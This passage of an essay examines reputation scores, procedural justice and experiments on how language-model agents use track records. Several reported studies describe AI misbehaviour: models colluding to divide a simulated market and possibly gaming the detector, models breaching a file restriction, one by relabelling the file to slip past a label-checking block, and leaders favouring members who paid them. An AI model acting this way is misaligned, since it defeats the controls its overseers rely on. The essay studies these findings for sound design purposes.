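1. The buyer keeps each report that a rater gives it, together with the outcomes of its own later dealings with the agent in question.
2. When the rater makes a new report, the buyer looks up earlier occasions when the rater said something similar.
3. It estimates from those outcomes how likely the new report is to be accurate.
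4. The less likely this is, the further the buyer shifts the report towards the starting position of knowing nothing.

For example, a rater tells the buyer that C succeeds nine times in ten. When this rater made the same claim about other agents, only half of the buyer's own jobs with them went well, so the buyer gives the report very little weight. This method can work even when most raters are lying, unlike methods that discard reports that differ from the majority.

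However, it needs a lot of history. The buyer must have heard from the same rater before and then dealt with the agents that rater described. Companies that trade regularly through a stable set of partners could build up this history. A buyer new to an open marketplace has none, even though it needs second-hand reports more than anyone.

### Permissions that grow with the record

A buyer need not choose between full trust and none. Combining the beta score with the threshold gives the largest loss that a buyer should risk on an agent:

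L < G × (r + 1) / (s + 1)

With a gain of 10 from a good job, the limit is 10 for A, about 63 for C and 330 for B. A can start immediately on jobs where little can go wrong. Each success raises its limit by 10, and its first failure cuts the limit in half. This lets newcomers get work, but a patient fraudster can use the same formula to work out how many honest jobs to do before cheating.

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, which applies this idea to permissions. An agent with a reputation score above some level could get standing access for routine, reversible tasks. An agent that delegates part of its work could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its active permissions and those of every agent further down the delegation chain.

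Two proposals from 2026 add more detail. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each has a single author, neither is a standard, and both expire in 2027 unless renewed.

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, is about an organisation's own agents. A separate program enforces the organisation's rules and keeps a signed log, from which it calculates five scores between 0 and 1:

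- whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often the rules permit its actions
- whether it asks a person for help at the right moments
- how often it reaches its goal
- how rarely it has to undo its own decisions
- whether it changes its approach after a refusal

Every agent starts at 0.5. The program can recommend a higher level of authority only when all five scores reach their thresholds, each is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the log shows no serious incident in the last 30 days. A person must then approve the increase, but operators may let reductions happen automatically. It makes sense to be stricter about increases because an agent with too much authority can do lasting damage, while one with too little wastes some time.

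Sato's scores fade with time, whereas Jøsang and Ismail's fade only as new jobs arrive. Sato's draft sets a default half-life of 30 to 60 days, depending on the score. An agent with 0.9 for reaching its goals would fall to 0.7 after 30 idle days and 0.6 after 60. The draft contradicts itself about bad scores. One rule prevents any score from rising without new evidence, but another lets scores below 0.5 drift back up to that level, so a failing agent could improve its score by doing nothing.

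The other draft, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), deals with agents from different organisations and is modelled on credit bureaus. Various providers would each calculate a trust score with their own formula, which could be secret, and sign the result. Whoever relied on the score would decide what it permits. New agents would start between 0.40 and 0.60. The score is separate from the strength of the identity check, so a thoroughly verified agent might score 0.30 because of poor conduct while a less verified one scores 0.85. Hood also suggests a maximum age for scores, from 24 hours for reading information down to 30 seconds for a payment.

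The beta score of 0.97 estimates a 97% chance that the next job will go well, so a buyer can compare it with L / (G + L). Neither draft's score is a probability. A score of 0.97 from one of Hood's providers could correspond to almost any success rate, and another provider might give the same agent 0.80. Before using such a score in the threshold rule, a buyer would have to find out how often agents with that score succeed. It would help if providers published their methods, as Hood recommends, but a table of past scores and outcomes would help more.

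### Who decides that a job was good?

All these formulas start with outcomes already labeled good or bad. Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to label them: the client can inspect the result, an outside auditor can inspect it, a cryptographic proof can verify it, or several agents can each give a verdict, with a reward for those in the majority. The researchers propose that agents divide a large task until each part is small enough to check.

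They also provide for disputes. The agent leaves a deposit before it starts, and the job counts as a success unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. A panel of people or AI agents then decides who loses the money. An error found after that period still hurts the agent's reputation.

Such procedures suit work with a right answer that someone can find with reasonable effort, such as identifying duplicates in a customer list. Strategic advice and judgements about unsettled scientific questions lack such an answer, and dividing that work into checkable parts may leave out the part that matters. Rewarding agents for matching the majority verdict is also risky here, because each agent does best by guessing what the others will say.

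Some systems measure something easier to count than the quality of an agent's work. Two of Sato's scores measure whether the rules permitted an agent's actions and whether the log shows that it reached its goal. An agent that gave poor advice within the rules could score well on both.

In *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, Iyengar (2026) proposes a different test for cases where nobody can look up the truth. Suppose an agent argues that a published drug trial is unsound. Independent reviewers first judge the trial on its own, then judge it again after reading the agent's case. Iyengar defines conviction as the probability that the agent's position matches the reviewers' second consensus. If the test used the first consensus, an agent would score badly for correctly overturning a common mistake. Reviewing an argument also usually takes less effort than redoing the work.

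An agent's reputation is then an average over many claims. A claim counts +1 if the second consensus supports the agent and −1 if it does not, multiplied by a weight that depends on how far the reviewers agree:

weight = (1 − H(before)) × (1 − H(after))

H is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when reviewers are evenly split and 0 when they are unanimous. If 99 per cent accept the trial at first and 99 per cent reject it after reading the agent's case, the weight is 0.84 and the agent gains a lot of credit. If the reviewers remain evenly split, the weight is zero, which Iyengar intends because disagreement among reviewers is not evidence that the agent is unreliable.

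The formula gives an agent no credit for settling an open question. If reviewers start out evenly split, the first factor is zero even if the agent's case convinces all of them. Research and strategic advice consist largely of open questions, where a buyer most needs another way to judge.

Iyengar's argument is theoretical and relies on independent reviewers who do not collude. Such reviewers may be hard to find among AI agents, since agents that run on the same model are likely to share its mistakes. Even independent reviewers can only report what convinced them. Iyengar guards against one kind of misleading persuasion by showing reviewers the original claim alongside the agent's case, but a well-made argument for a false conclusion could still convince them and raise the agent's reputation.

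## How far does the comparison with procedural justice hold?

Agent C's 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones give it a score of 0.86, just short of the 0.90 that the buyer requires. C's operator may have a grievance if one of the bad ratings came from a client who had sent a corrupted file. Courts, employers and credit bureaus face similar complaints, and psychologists have studied since the 1970s what makes people regard such decisions as fair. Their subject is procedural justice, the fairness of the process by which someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of its outcome. It suggests an argument for earned trust:

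1. Fair institutions judge people by their conduct, under known rules and on evidence, and disregard their status.
2. Institutions can judge software agents in the same way.
3. Trust in an agent should therefore follow its recorded conduct.

This argument conflates two ideas. The first is that conduct is a better basis for a judgement than status. The second, which most of the research is about, is that people accept a judgement more readily when they think the process was fair.

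### What researchers found about people

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker had students take part in mock disputes and varied who gathered and presented the evidence. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), they reported that participants thought a trial was fairer when each side presented its own case than when an investigator working for the judge did so, and that even the losers tended to agree. Thibaut and Walker called each side's influence over the presentation of its case "process control". *Organizational Justice*, an overview of the field, explains this as the chance to voice one's concerns to try to affect the outcome.

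In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed that people judge procedures for sharing out rewards such as pay by six rules: consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability, representativeness and ethicality. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed later studies in *An integrative framework* and concluded that fair procedures affect people's reactions most when the outcome goes against them.

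Tom Tyler, also a psychologist, argued in a 1990 book that people who regard the authorities as legitimate obey the law because "they believe that they ought to", whatever the risk of punishment. According to *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020), most definitions of fair treatment in this research have three elements: the authority shows respect, decides neutrally and lets people explain themselves. The theory is that such treatment makes an authority seem legitimate, which leads people to comply.

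Sunshine and Tyler tested the theory with two surveys of New Yorkers in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* (2003). They asked residents how legitimate the police were, how likely the police were to catch wrongdoers, how well the police fought crime and how fairly they distributed services. They then compared how well the answers predicted whether people said they obeyed the law, whether they would help the police, and whether they would support giving the police more power. Legitimacy was a strong predictor, and it depended mainly on whether people thought the police followed fair procedures.

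Such surveys show which opinions go together but not which came first. Someone who already respects the police may describe an ordinary traffic stop as fair, and someone who often breaks the law may call the police illegitimate to excuse doing so.

In a 2017 exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance are closely associated in people's answers. But they argued that nobody had shown that a policy of treating citizens more fairly would make them obey the law more. Tyler agreed that there was little research on this in policing itself, but replied that large literatures in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about how plainly to tell policy makers that the evidence was limited.

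In their 2020 update, Nagin and Telep added the deeper objection that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from history, family and neighbourhood, so a few polite encounters may change little. They also doubted that fair treatment would reduce crimes such as robbery, because the legitimacy of laws against these crimes doesn't depend on the police. They did find encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes, and they valued fair treatment for its own sake.

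Experiments have since supported the first half of Tyler's theory. Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, gave adolescents a story about a police officer and varied whether he listened and whether he acted impartially. Adolescents rated the officer as fairer and more legitimate when he did either, although in some comparisons those who had broken the law more often rated him as less fair. Posch's thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, used a randomised trial in Scotland and several other experiments, and also found that fair procedure is central to how encounters with the police affect people's views.

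There is therefore reasonably good evidence that fair treatment improves people's opinion of an authority, but much weaker evidence that it improves their conduct. Designers can't rely on research on people to expect that a fair reputation system will make agents behave better.

### Does fairness require judging conduct?

Human institutions often judge people by status rather than conduct. A hospital turns away a surgeon without a licence, however well he operates. A procedure can also be fair without considering conduct at all. Suppose a marketplace admits only agents whose operators hold a security certificate, applies the rule to everyone, checks the certificates carefully and hears appeals. It would be granting assumed trust by a fair procedure. By contrast, a secret score that accurately predicted failures would judge conduct but give a rejected agent's operator no reason to accept the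 result.

The second premise holds better. A recorder can log what an agent did, and clients can rate the results. It is harder to say whose conduct the record describes, since an operator can replace the model without changing the agent's name.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if conduct predicted future work better than status does. A court looks at past conduct to decide what a person deserves, but a buyer wants to know how the next job will go, and a record helps only as far as it predicts that. In the earlier example, where nine in ten newcomers with a verified company name did well, A scored 0.90 on its name alone, more than C scores on its record, so status is the better guide there. Whether conduct generally predicts better than status is a statistical question that a theory of fairness cannot settle.

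### Leventhal's rules in a reputation system

Procedural justice is more useful to the designers of the record-keeping system, because each of Leventhal's rules corresponds to something they can build.

| Rule | What it requires | Feature of a reputation system |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, over time | One formula for all agents, whoever operates them |
| Bias suppression | Decision-makers without a personal stake or fixed prejudice | Raters who gain nothing from the result |
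| Accuracy | Good information | Provenance records behind each rating |
| Correctability | A way to reverse wrong decisions | An appeal that changes the entry and every score based on it |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of all affected groups | A right of reply for operators, and a say in the rules |
| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | No deception, and no exposure of clients' data |

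Bias suppression is hard to achieve because the client usually knows the most about the job and also has a stake in the rating. A client who wants a refund has a motive to call good work bad. The system therefore has to rely more on evidence and appeals.

Consistency can conflict with accuracy. The TRAVOS model lets each buyer give less weight to raters who have misled it before, so the same agent can get different scores from different buyers. These differences seem acceptable when a buyer is making its own decision, but they would be a fault in a score that a marketplace publishes for everyone.

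Appeals matter most for agents with short records. If C's operator shows that one of the two bad ratings was a mistake and the marketplace changes it to a good one, C's score rises from 0.86 to 20/22, or 0.91, which passes the buyer's threshold. The same correction would raise B's score only from 0.97 to 0.98.

In the earlier steel example, a right of reply would have let the writing agent's operator use the linked entries to show that the outdated price came from the fetching agent.

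Who should run such a hearing depends on the kind of dispute. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes over who should get what. They recommended that a neutral third party control both the evidence and the decision in disputes about truth, but that the parties present their own evidence in conflicts of interest. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, discusses this scheme and its gaps. A disputed rating involves both kinds, because the date of a price list is a matter of fact, but the writer and the fetcher each have an interest in blaming the other. A sensible compromise would be for each operator to submit records and for a neutral reviewer to collect any that are missing.

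Operators may prefer a neutral reviewer anyway. *How litigants evaluate the characteristics of legal procedures* reports a survey of 413 people with civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures controlled by a third party, particularly if a lawyer spoke for them, and least liked having to speak freely with the other side.

### Due process for scores

The closest precedent for an agent's reputation score is probably a person's credit score. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, proposed safeguards for people whom automated systems score, based on the American tradition of due process. They give people different rights at each of four steps:

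1. When a firm gathers data, people should be able to inspect it, learn its source and dispute errors.
2. When the firm calculates a score, the method should ideally be public. If a trade secret deserves protection, independent experts should review the method in private.
3. When the firm passes the score on, it should notify the person.
4. When others use the score in critical fields such as employment, insurance or health care, the scoring system should need a licence and undergo audits.

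They also want an unalterable audit trail, so that people can find out how a system reached their score and challenge its mistakes.

US law has covered part of the first step since 1970. Consumers can inspect their credit records, demand corrections and add a note if a dispute remains unresolved. But the law doesn't require credit bureaus to reveal how they turn a history into a score. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus, on a scale from 300 to 850. They take this as evidence that many scores are arbitrary.

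Hood's draft standard for agents could repeat the problem, because each provider could keep its formula secret. An operator could then correct a false entry without learning why two providers score its agent differently. If a provider uses the beta formula, which is public, the operator can calculate how a correction would change the score. For more complicated formulas, Citron and Pasquale suggest software that would let people change an item in their history and see how the score changes. Bureaus that can't predict future scores could still show how a decision would have affected past ones.

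Credit bureaus object that people would manipulate a public formula. Citron and Pasquale concede this for incidental signs of good credit. If everyone learned that four accounts were the ideal number, for example, people desperate for a loan would open four. But they answer that most signs of good credit are expensive to fake. This is less reassuring for agents, since an operator could create a hundred tiny jobs for its own agent at little cost. A marketplace may have good reason to keep its fraud detection methods secret, but this doesn't justify hiding the entries or the reason for a low score.

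Scores can also bring about what they predict. A borrower with a low score pays more interest and so becomes more likely to default. If every buyer requires 0.90, C, with a score of 0.86, will get no work and can't improve its record. Small, low-risk jobs would give it a chance to do so, so a marketplace has reason to offer them for fairness as well as efficiency.

### A refusal to hire is a bet

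In criminal law, the presumption of innocence protects people from punishment without proof. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

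A buyer that gave agents the same protection would refuse an agent only if it was more than 91 per cent likely to fail, so it would have to hire an agent that failed at nine jobs in ten. A has done nothing wrong, but with no other information its score is 0.50, far below the buyer's threshold. The buyer owes A no presumption of reliability, although this means honest newcomers also lose work.

The comparison with a court fits better when a marketplace bans an agent or takes its deposit. Either sanction takes away something the operator had, and a ban cuts the agent off from every buyer at once. A low score that all buyers rely on can have nearly the same effect. It seems right to require stronger evidence for these decisions than for one buyer's refusal.

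A marketplace can't wait for a full hearing before cutting off an agent that appears to be leaking customer lists. The automatic reductions of authority in Sato's draft are reasonable as a precaution, but a reduction that stays in place without review becomes a penalty that nobody has justified.

### Who has to accept the process?

LaTour, Houlden and colleagues wrote in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only by considering how participants perceive them. They were writing about people. An AI agent may not care whether anyone listens to it or treats it with respect, and research on how people react to the police is no evidence that it does.

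Its operator may care a great deal, because it loses income when the agent's score falls. The operator can also contest the rating, withhold its logs or move to another marketplace. Operators whose agents score badly are the most likely to leave, and according to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, fair procedures matter most to people with bad outcomes. So fair procedures would plausibly keep more operators in the system, though the research on police and courts doesn't test this.

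An appeal can expose errors, so it is useful even if nobody feels better for it. An agent with no feelings about a rating may still have the log entry that proves the rating wrong.

Acceptance can also be a poor measure of fairness. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher argues that tactics still need moral and legal scrutiny even if research shows that they help the police gain compliance. A marketplace could publish a courteous appeals form, thank every operator for its comments and never change a score. This might satisfy some operators for a while, but it would not make the scores more accurate.

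### Published rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment on whether public rules change how agents behave. In a simulated market, two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price. Earlier research had found that language models in such a market tend to divide it without being told to collude, with each firm concentrating on one product and largely leaving the other to its rival.

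The experiment compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned.** The models only had to maximise long-run profit.
- **Constitutional.** The prompt also contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. It mentioned possible monitoring, but there were no penalties.
- **Institutional.** A program watched for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and applied a published set of rules. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit in a round, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to a temporary suspension.

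The institutional regime also gave firms ways to return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two rounds of improvement earned a credit that could reduce a fine. Each firm received a notice every round stating its status and what it had to do to recover. An append-only log recorded each action with the evidence for it.

The researchers ran each regime 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the levels expected from competing firms.

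| Result | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institutional regime reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The firms didn't simply obey the institution, which took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

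These results support deterrence more than procedural justice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties around the condition p × S ≥ extra profit, where p is the chance that the institution detects collusion and acts, and S is the expected cost of the penalty. If dividing the market adds $300 a round and p is one half, the penalty must cost at least $600. The researchers explicitly assume that agents need not accept the rule as right. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (Tyler, 2015) presents legitimacy as an alternative to this reliance on sanctions.

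The experiment also can't show whether the fairer features of the institution helped, because the institutional regime added fines, notices, advice and ways to regain good standing together. To isolate the effect of fair procedure, researchers would have to compare this regime with one that had the same fines but secret rules, or no way to regain good standing. And since the institution penalised the same patterns that the researchers used to grade collusion, some firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while still keeping prices high. The drop in profit doesn't rule this out, because fines may account for part of it. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage such gaming.

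By Leventhal's standards, the institution does well on consistency and poorly on correctability. A penalised firm can earn back its standing, but it can't argue that it was innocent. It gets no relief from penalties while a measure of concentration is above 0.65, which in a two-firm market means that one firm makes more than about 77 per cent of a product. A firm might reach that share simply because it can make the product more cheaply, but the rules give it no chance to explain this.

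*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes close to drawing the comparison with procedural justice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that sanctions between agents need institutions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Neither their abstract nor their poster mentions procedural justice, though the poster lists legal and justice settings as a source of ideas, along with economics, computer networking and anthropology. They plan experiments that vary enforcement and ways of repairing cooperation, which could provide the comparison that *Institutional AI* lacks.

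### Fair rules with a false record

A precise written rule can be enough. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested language models that handled a restricted file for an organisation called Alpha. A specialist at another organisation, Beta, offered a better result than Alpha's own, but the models were allowed to send Beta the file only after approval or authorised removal of the sensitive content. Without any rule in the prompt, the models broke the restriction in 46 of 384 runs. With a short rule they broke it in 27, and with a detailed rule in none.

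The detailed rule probably succeeded where the ban on collusion failed because it covered one identifiable act, and because asking for approval was almost as rewarding as breaking the rule. The ban in the market experiment covered a pattern that can emerge from many separate decisions, and the prompt that contained it also told each firm to maximise its profit.

Abdullah X also tested two programs designed to block forbidden transfers. One checked the file's current label, and the other checked the original permission and any genuine approval since. Both applied their rule to every request, but in 96 runs the model could change the label through an ordinary operation such as relabelling, which gave it no new authority. In those runs, the program that checked the label allowed 22 forbidden transfers, and the one that checked permission and approvals allowed none. In one case, a model identified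 the label as what was blocking the transfer, relabelled the file and sent it.

Reputation systems have the same weakness. A marketplace could appear to follow all six of Leventhal's rules and still give B a high score for confidentiality, because clients who receive a clean list rarely find out whether B kept a copy. An appeal wouldn't help, since neither B nor a satisfied client has reason to make one. The marketplace would have to look for leaks itself, for example by planting invented customers in some of the lists and watching whether anyone contacts them.

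## Do language-model agents act on each other's track records?

A buyer's agent that calculates beta scores will prefer B, at 0.97, to C, at 0.86. An agent that runs on a language model may instead read both histories and both offers and choose without calculating a score, and a confident offer might influence its choice more than a hundred logged jobs. Several research groups have tested how much such histories affect models' decisions. Some had models decide whose answer to believe, and others had them play games in which each player can gain by cheating.

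### Whose answer to believe

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave a model a problem, two other agents' answers to it, and a history of those agents' answers to five earlier problems. One agent had been right every time and the other wrong every time. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on maths and programming problems, rewarding them for correct final answers.

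To find out whether the trained models relied on the history, the researchers reversed the agents' roles on the final problem. The agent with the perfect record now gave a wrong answer, and the agent with the terrible record gave the right one. A model that went by the records should have done much worse. In another test, both agents were wrong. These are the models' accuracy figures when the agents showed their reasoning:

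| Model and problems | Usual roles | Roles reversed | Both agents wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, maths | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, programming | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, programming | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The reversal made little difference, so the models had mostly ignored the records. Ignoring them did no harm, because a model that can tell a sound solution from a faulty one doesn't need to know who wrote it. But the models often failed to notice when both solutions were faulty. In those cases, Qwen solved fewer of the maths problems than the 64.9 per cent it solved when trained to work alone.

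When the agents gave only their answers, the models had less to judge by. Reversing the roles then lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in three of the four cases, which suggests that the records had some influence, but it raised accuracy by 8 points in the fourth.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose having the model study the history separately. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each agent. It then sees the profiles, the new problem and the new answers, but not the history. Even without training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the programming problems from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent when the agents gave only their answers.

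Training helped more when it also rewarded the model for naming the more reliable agent at the end of the profile step. Qwen then reached 89.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.7 per cent for a version trained to do everything in one step. Adding the same reward to the one-step version reduced its accuracy to 55.4 per cent, because the model learned to guess the reliable agent from the new answers instead of the history.

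The researchers also tried the two steps on larger models without training them. In the hardest setup, four agents answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and three of them defended wrong answers with plausible reasoning, so a model that agreed with most of its peers would answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.8 per cent without the history and 98.9 per cent with the history and the two steps. GPT-5.2 improved from 82.2 to 87.8 per cent.

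The gains were smaller, and accuracy sometimes fell, when the four agents were different models that all tried to answer correctly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5 to 85.0 per cent, a difference of three answers on a test of only 40 questions. The strongest of the four agents was also Gemini 3 Flash, so the model had little to learn from it.

Larger models may use records that small ones don't, but these results don't show which part of the method helped the larger models. The comparison versions received no history, so including the history in an ordinary prompt might have worked just as well.

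The records were also unusually easy to read. The larger models picked out the most reliable agent more than 85 per cent of the time, but even the hardest setup only required them to tell an agent that was always right from three that were always wrong. B and C, which do 98 and 90 per cent of their jobs well, are much harder to tell apart.

Relying on records is harmful when a good agent turns bad. With the two steps in place, reversing the roles reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40 per cent.

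### Good records in games where cheating pays

An agent gains nothing by giving a wrong answer in these tests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which an agent can gain by cheating. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *CoopEval*'s version, both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets none. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

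The researchers tested six models on this game and three others, telling each model to maximise its own points. They compared several arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. The last column shows how far each one moved average payoffs from the level where everyone defects (0 per cent) towards the level where everyone cooperates (100 per cent).

| Arrangement | How it works | Result |
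|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Repetition | Players keep the same partner and remember past rounds | 59% |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, and each player sees what its partner did in the last three rounds | 32% |
| Extended reputation | Players also see the records of their partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
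| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their choices | 80% |

In theory, rational players could sustain full cooperation under any of the five arrangements if, in repeated games, they expect enough further rounds. The weak results for reputation therefore come from how the models played. Records of earlier partners reduced cooperation, and a longer history also reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma.

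The most surprising result was that, under the reputation rules, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected.

Timing may explain part of this. Partners lacked a history only in the opening round. In later rounds, a partner who had just cooperated might have defected shortly before that, and the models had had time to see other players defect.

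The payoffs suggest another explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player one extra point whether the partner cooperates or defects. A partner's good record therefore gives a player no immediate reason to cooperate, and may even mark that partner as safe to exploit. The only reason to cooperate is the effect on the player's own record, which future partners will see. In their written reasoning under the reputation rules, the models often mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions but did not mention returning favours.

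Hiring an agent is more like the trust game, another of the four games. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns. The investor gains only if the other player shares, so the investor can use a record directly. In this game the basic reputation arrangement achieved 67 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 41 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 per cent in the traveller's dilemma, where players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The overall figure of 32 per cent therefore probably understates how useful records would be to a buyer.

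### Gossip and the choice of partners

Reputation worked much better in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025), which tested groups of 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of the other, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the other agent, and it decided whether to keep the connection for future rounds. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, joined a voluntary energy-saving scheme and completed investments successfully.

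| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

One likely reason for the difference from CoopEval is that these agents could drop bad partners. A buyer's agent can hire someone else, whereas CoopEval's software assigned partners at random. An agent there could respond to a bad record only by defecting, which then damaged its own record.

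Ren and colleagues also instructed some of their agents to put the common good first, whereas every model in CoopEval played for its own points. The instruction was not enough by itself, since cooperation collapsed without reputations. But the agents that received it may have given the others partners worth staying connected to.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed both advantages. Every agent was self-interested, and the software paired agents at random, never matching the same two twice. In each pairing, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. The recipient then posted a public message about what the donor had done, in one of five graded tones.

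Without these messages, six of the eight models they tested never cooperated when the game had no fixed end, and the other two cooperated 8 and 36 per cent of the time. With the messages, cooperation ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Some of these averages come from runs that differed widely. Public messages also raised overall payoffs in a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their products.

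Since these agents could not choose their partners, something else must explain why reputation worked, and the wording of the messages seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant, and even then several models cooperated less. Unlike a sentence, a 0 can't convey that a donor refused to help because the recipient was a known cheat. A summary such as "98 good, 2 bad" likewise leaves out why two clients were unhappy.

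The models also differed in how much future rounds affected their choices. In a game with a known last round, where theory predicts that cooperation will break down, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate even when gossip was available, while some ordinary chat models cooperated anyway. In the open-ended game, cooperation generally rose as future payoffs counted for more. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite in the prisoner's dilemma, where reputation worked slightly better when the game was more likely to end soon. That result is hard to explain if the players were acting to protect their future reputations.

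Agents did respond to each other's bad conduct. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, the others helped it less and less. The team also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

However, the records that language models write about each other may be too positive. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the experiment by Ren and colleagues was positive. In the donation game, reasoning models usually criticised agents that refused to help, but chat models mostly made neutral comments. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) likewise found current models too forgiving as judges of reputation and reluctant to support punishment when somebody first takes advantage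 of a group. If the clients who rated B were models like these, B's 98 good ratings are weaker evidence than they seem.

Visible records can also spread bad behaviour. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, had groups of five agents contribute to a shared fund under a leader who could fine them. One member in each group never contributed and offered the leader a small payment every round. Showing everyone the past contributions, payments and fines significantly lowered group earnings in five of six combinations of model and leader's instructions. In groups running on GPT-5.6 Luna, leaders were more lenient towards members who offered payments, and publishing the history let the others see that this worked.

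### A group's name or an agent's own conduct

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of identity with conduct, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each experiment placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. After ten rounds of sharing points, each agent had ten points to divide between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself.

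For the crucial test, Chen wrote the history of the ten rounds so that members of each group generally favoured their own side, with two exceptions. The candidate from the agent's own group had always given it 0 to 2 points out of ten, while the candidate from the other group had always given it 8 to 10. The agent would therefore reward the candidate from its own group if it went by group membership, and the other candidate if it went by conduct.

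Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider, by margins from 1.3 points for GPT-4o to 8.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest favoured the insider, by up to 4.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 favoured the outsider by more than 4 points, while Haiku 4.5 was nearly neutral.

The prompt in this test did not show the candidates' groups, although an agent could infer them from the history. When the prompt did show them, some mid-sized models shifted back towards favouring their own group. GPT-4o went from favouring the outsider by 1.3 points to favouring the insider by 1.4. A prominent label can therefore outweigh a record that the same model would otherwise follow, which is a reason not to put a company's name at the top of an agent's profile and the agent's history at the bottom.

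Group labels mattered more when an agent had no record of its own. Models that had seen their group favour its own members usually favoured strangers with the same label. When they had seen their group favour the other group instead, they did that too. They seem to have treated the label as evidence of how its holders behave, much as a buyer might judge a new agent by the record of others from the same company.

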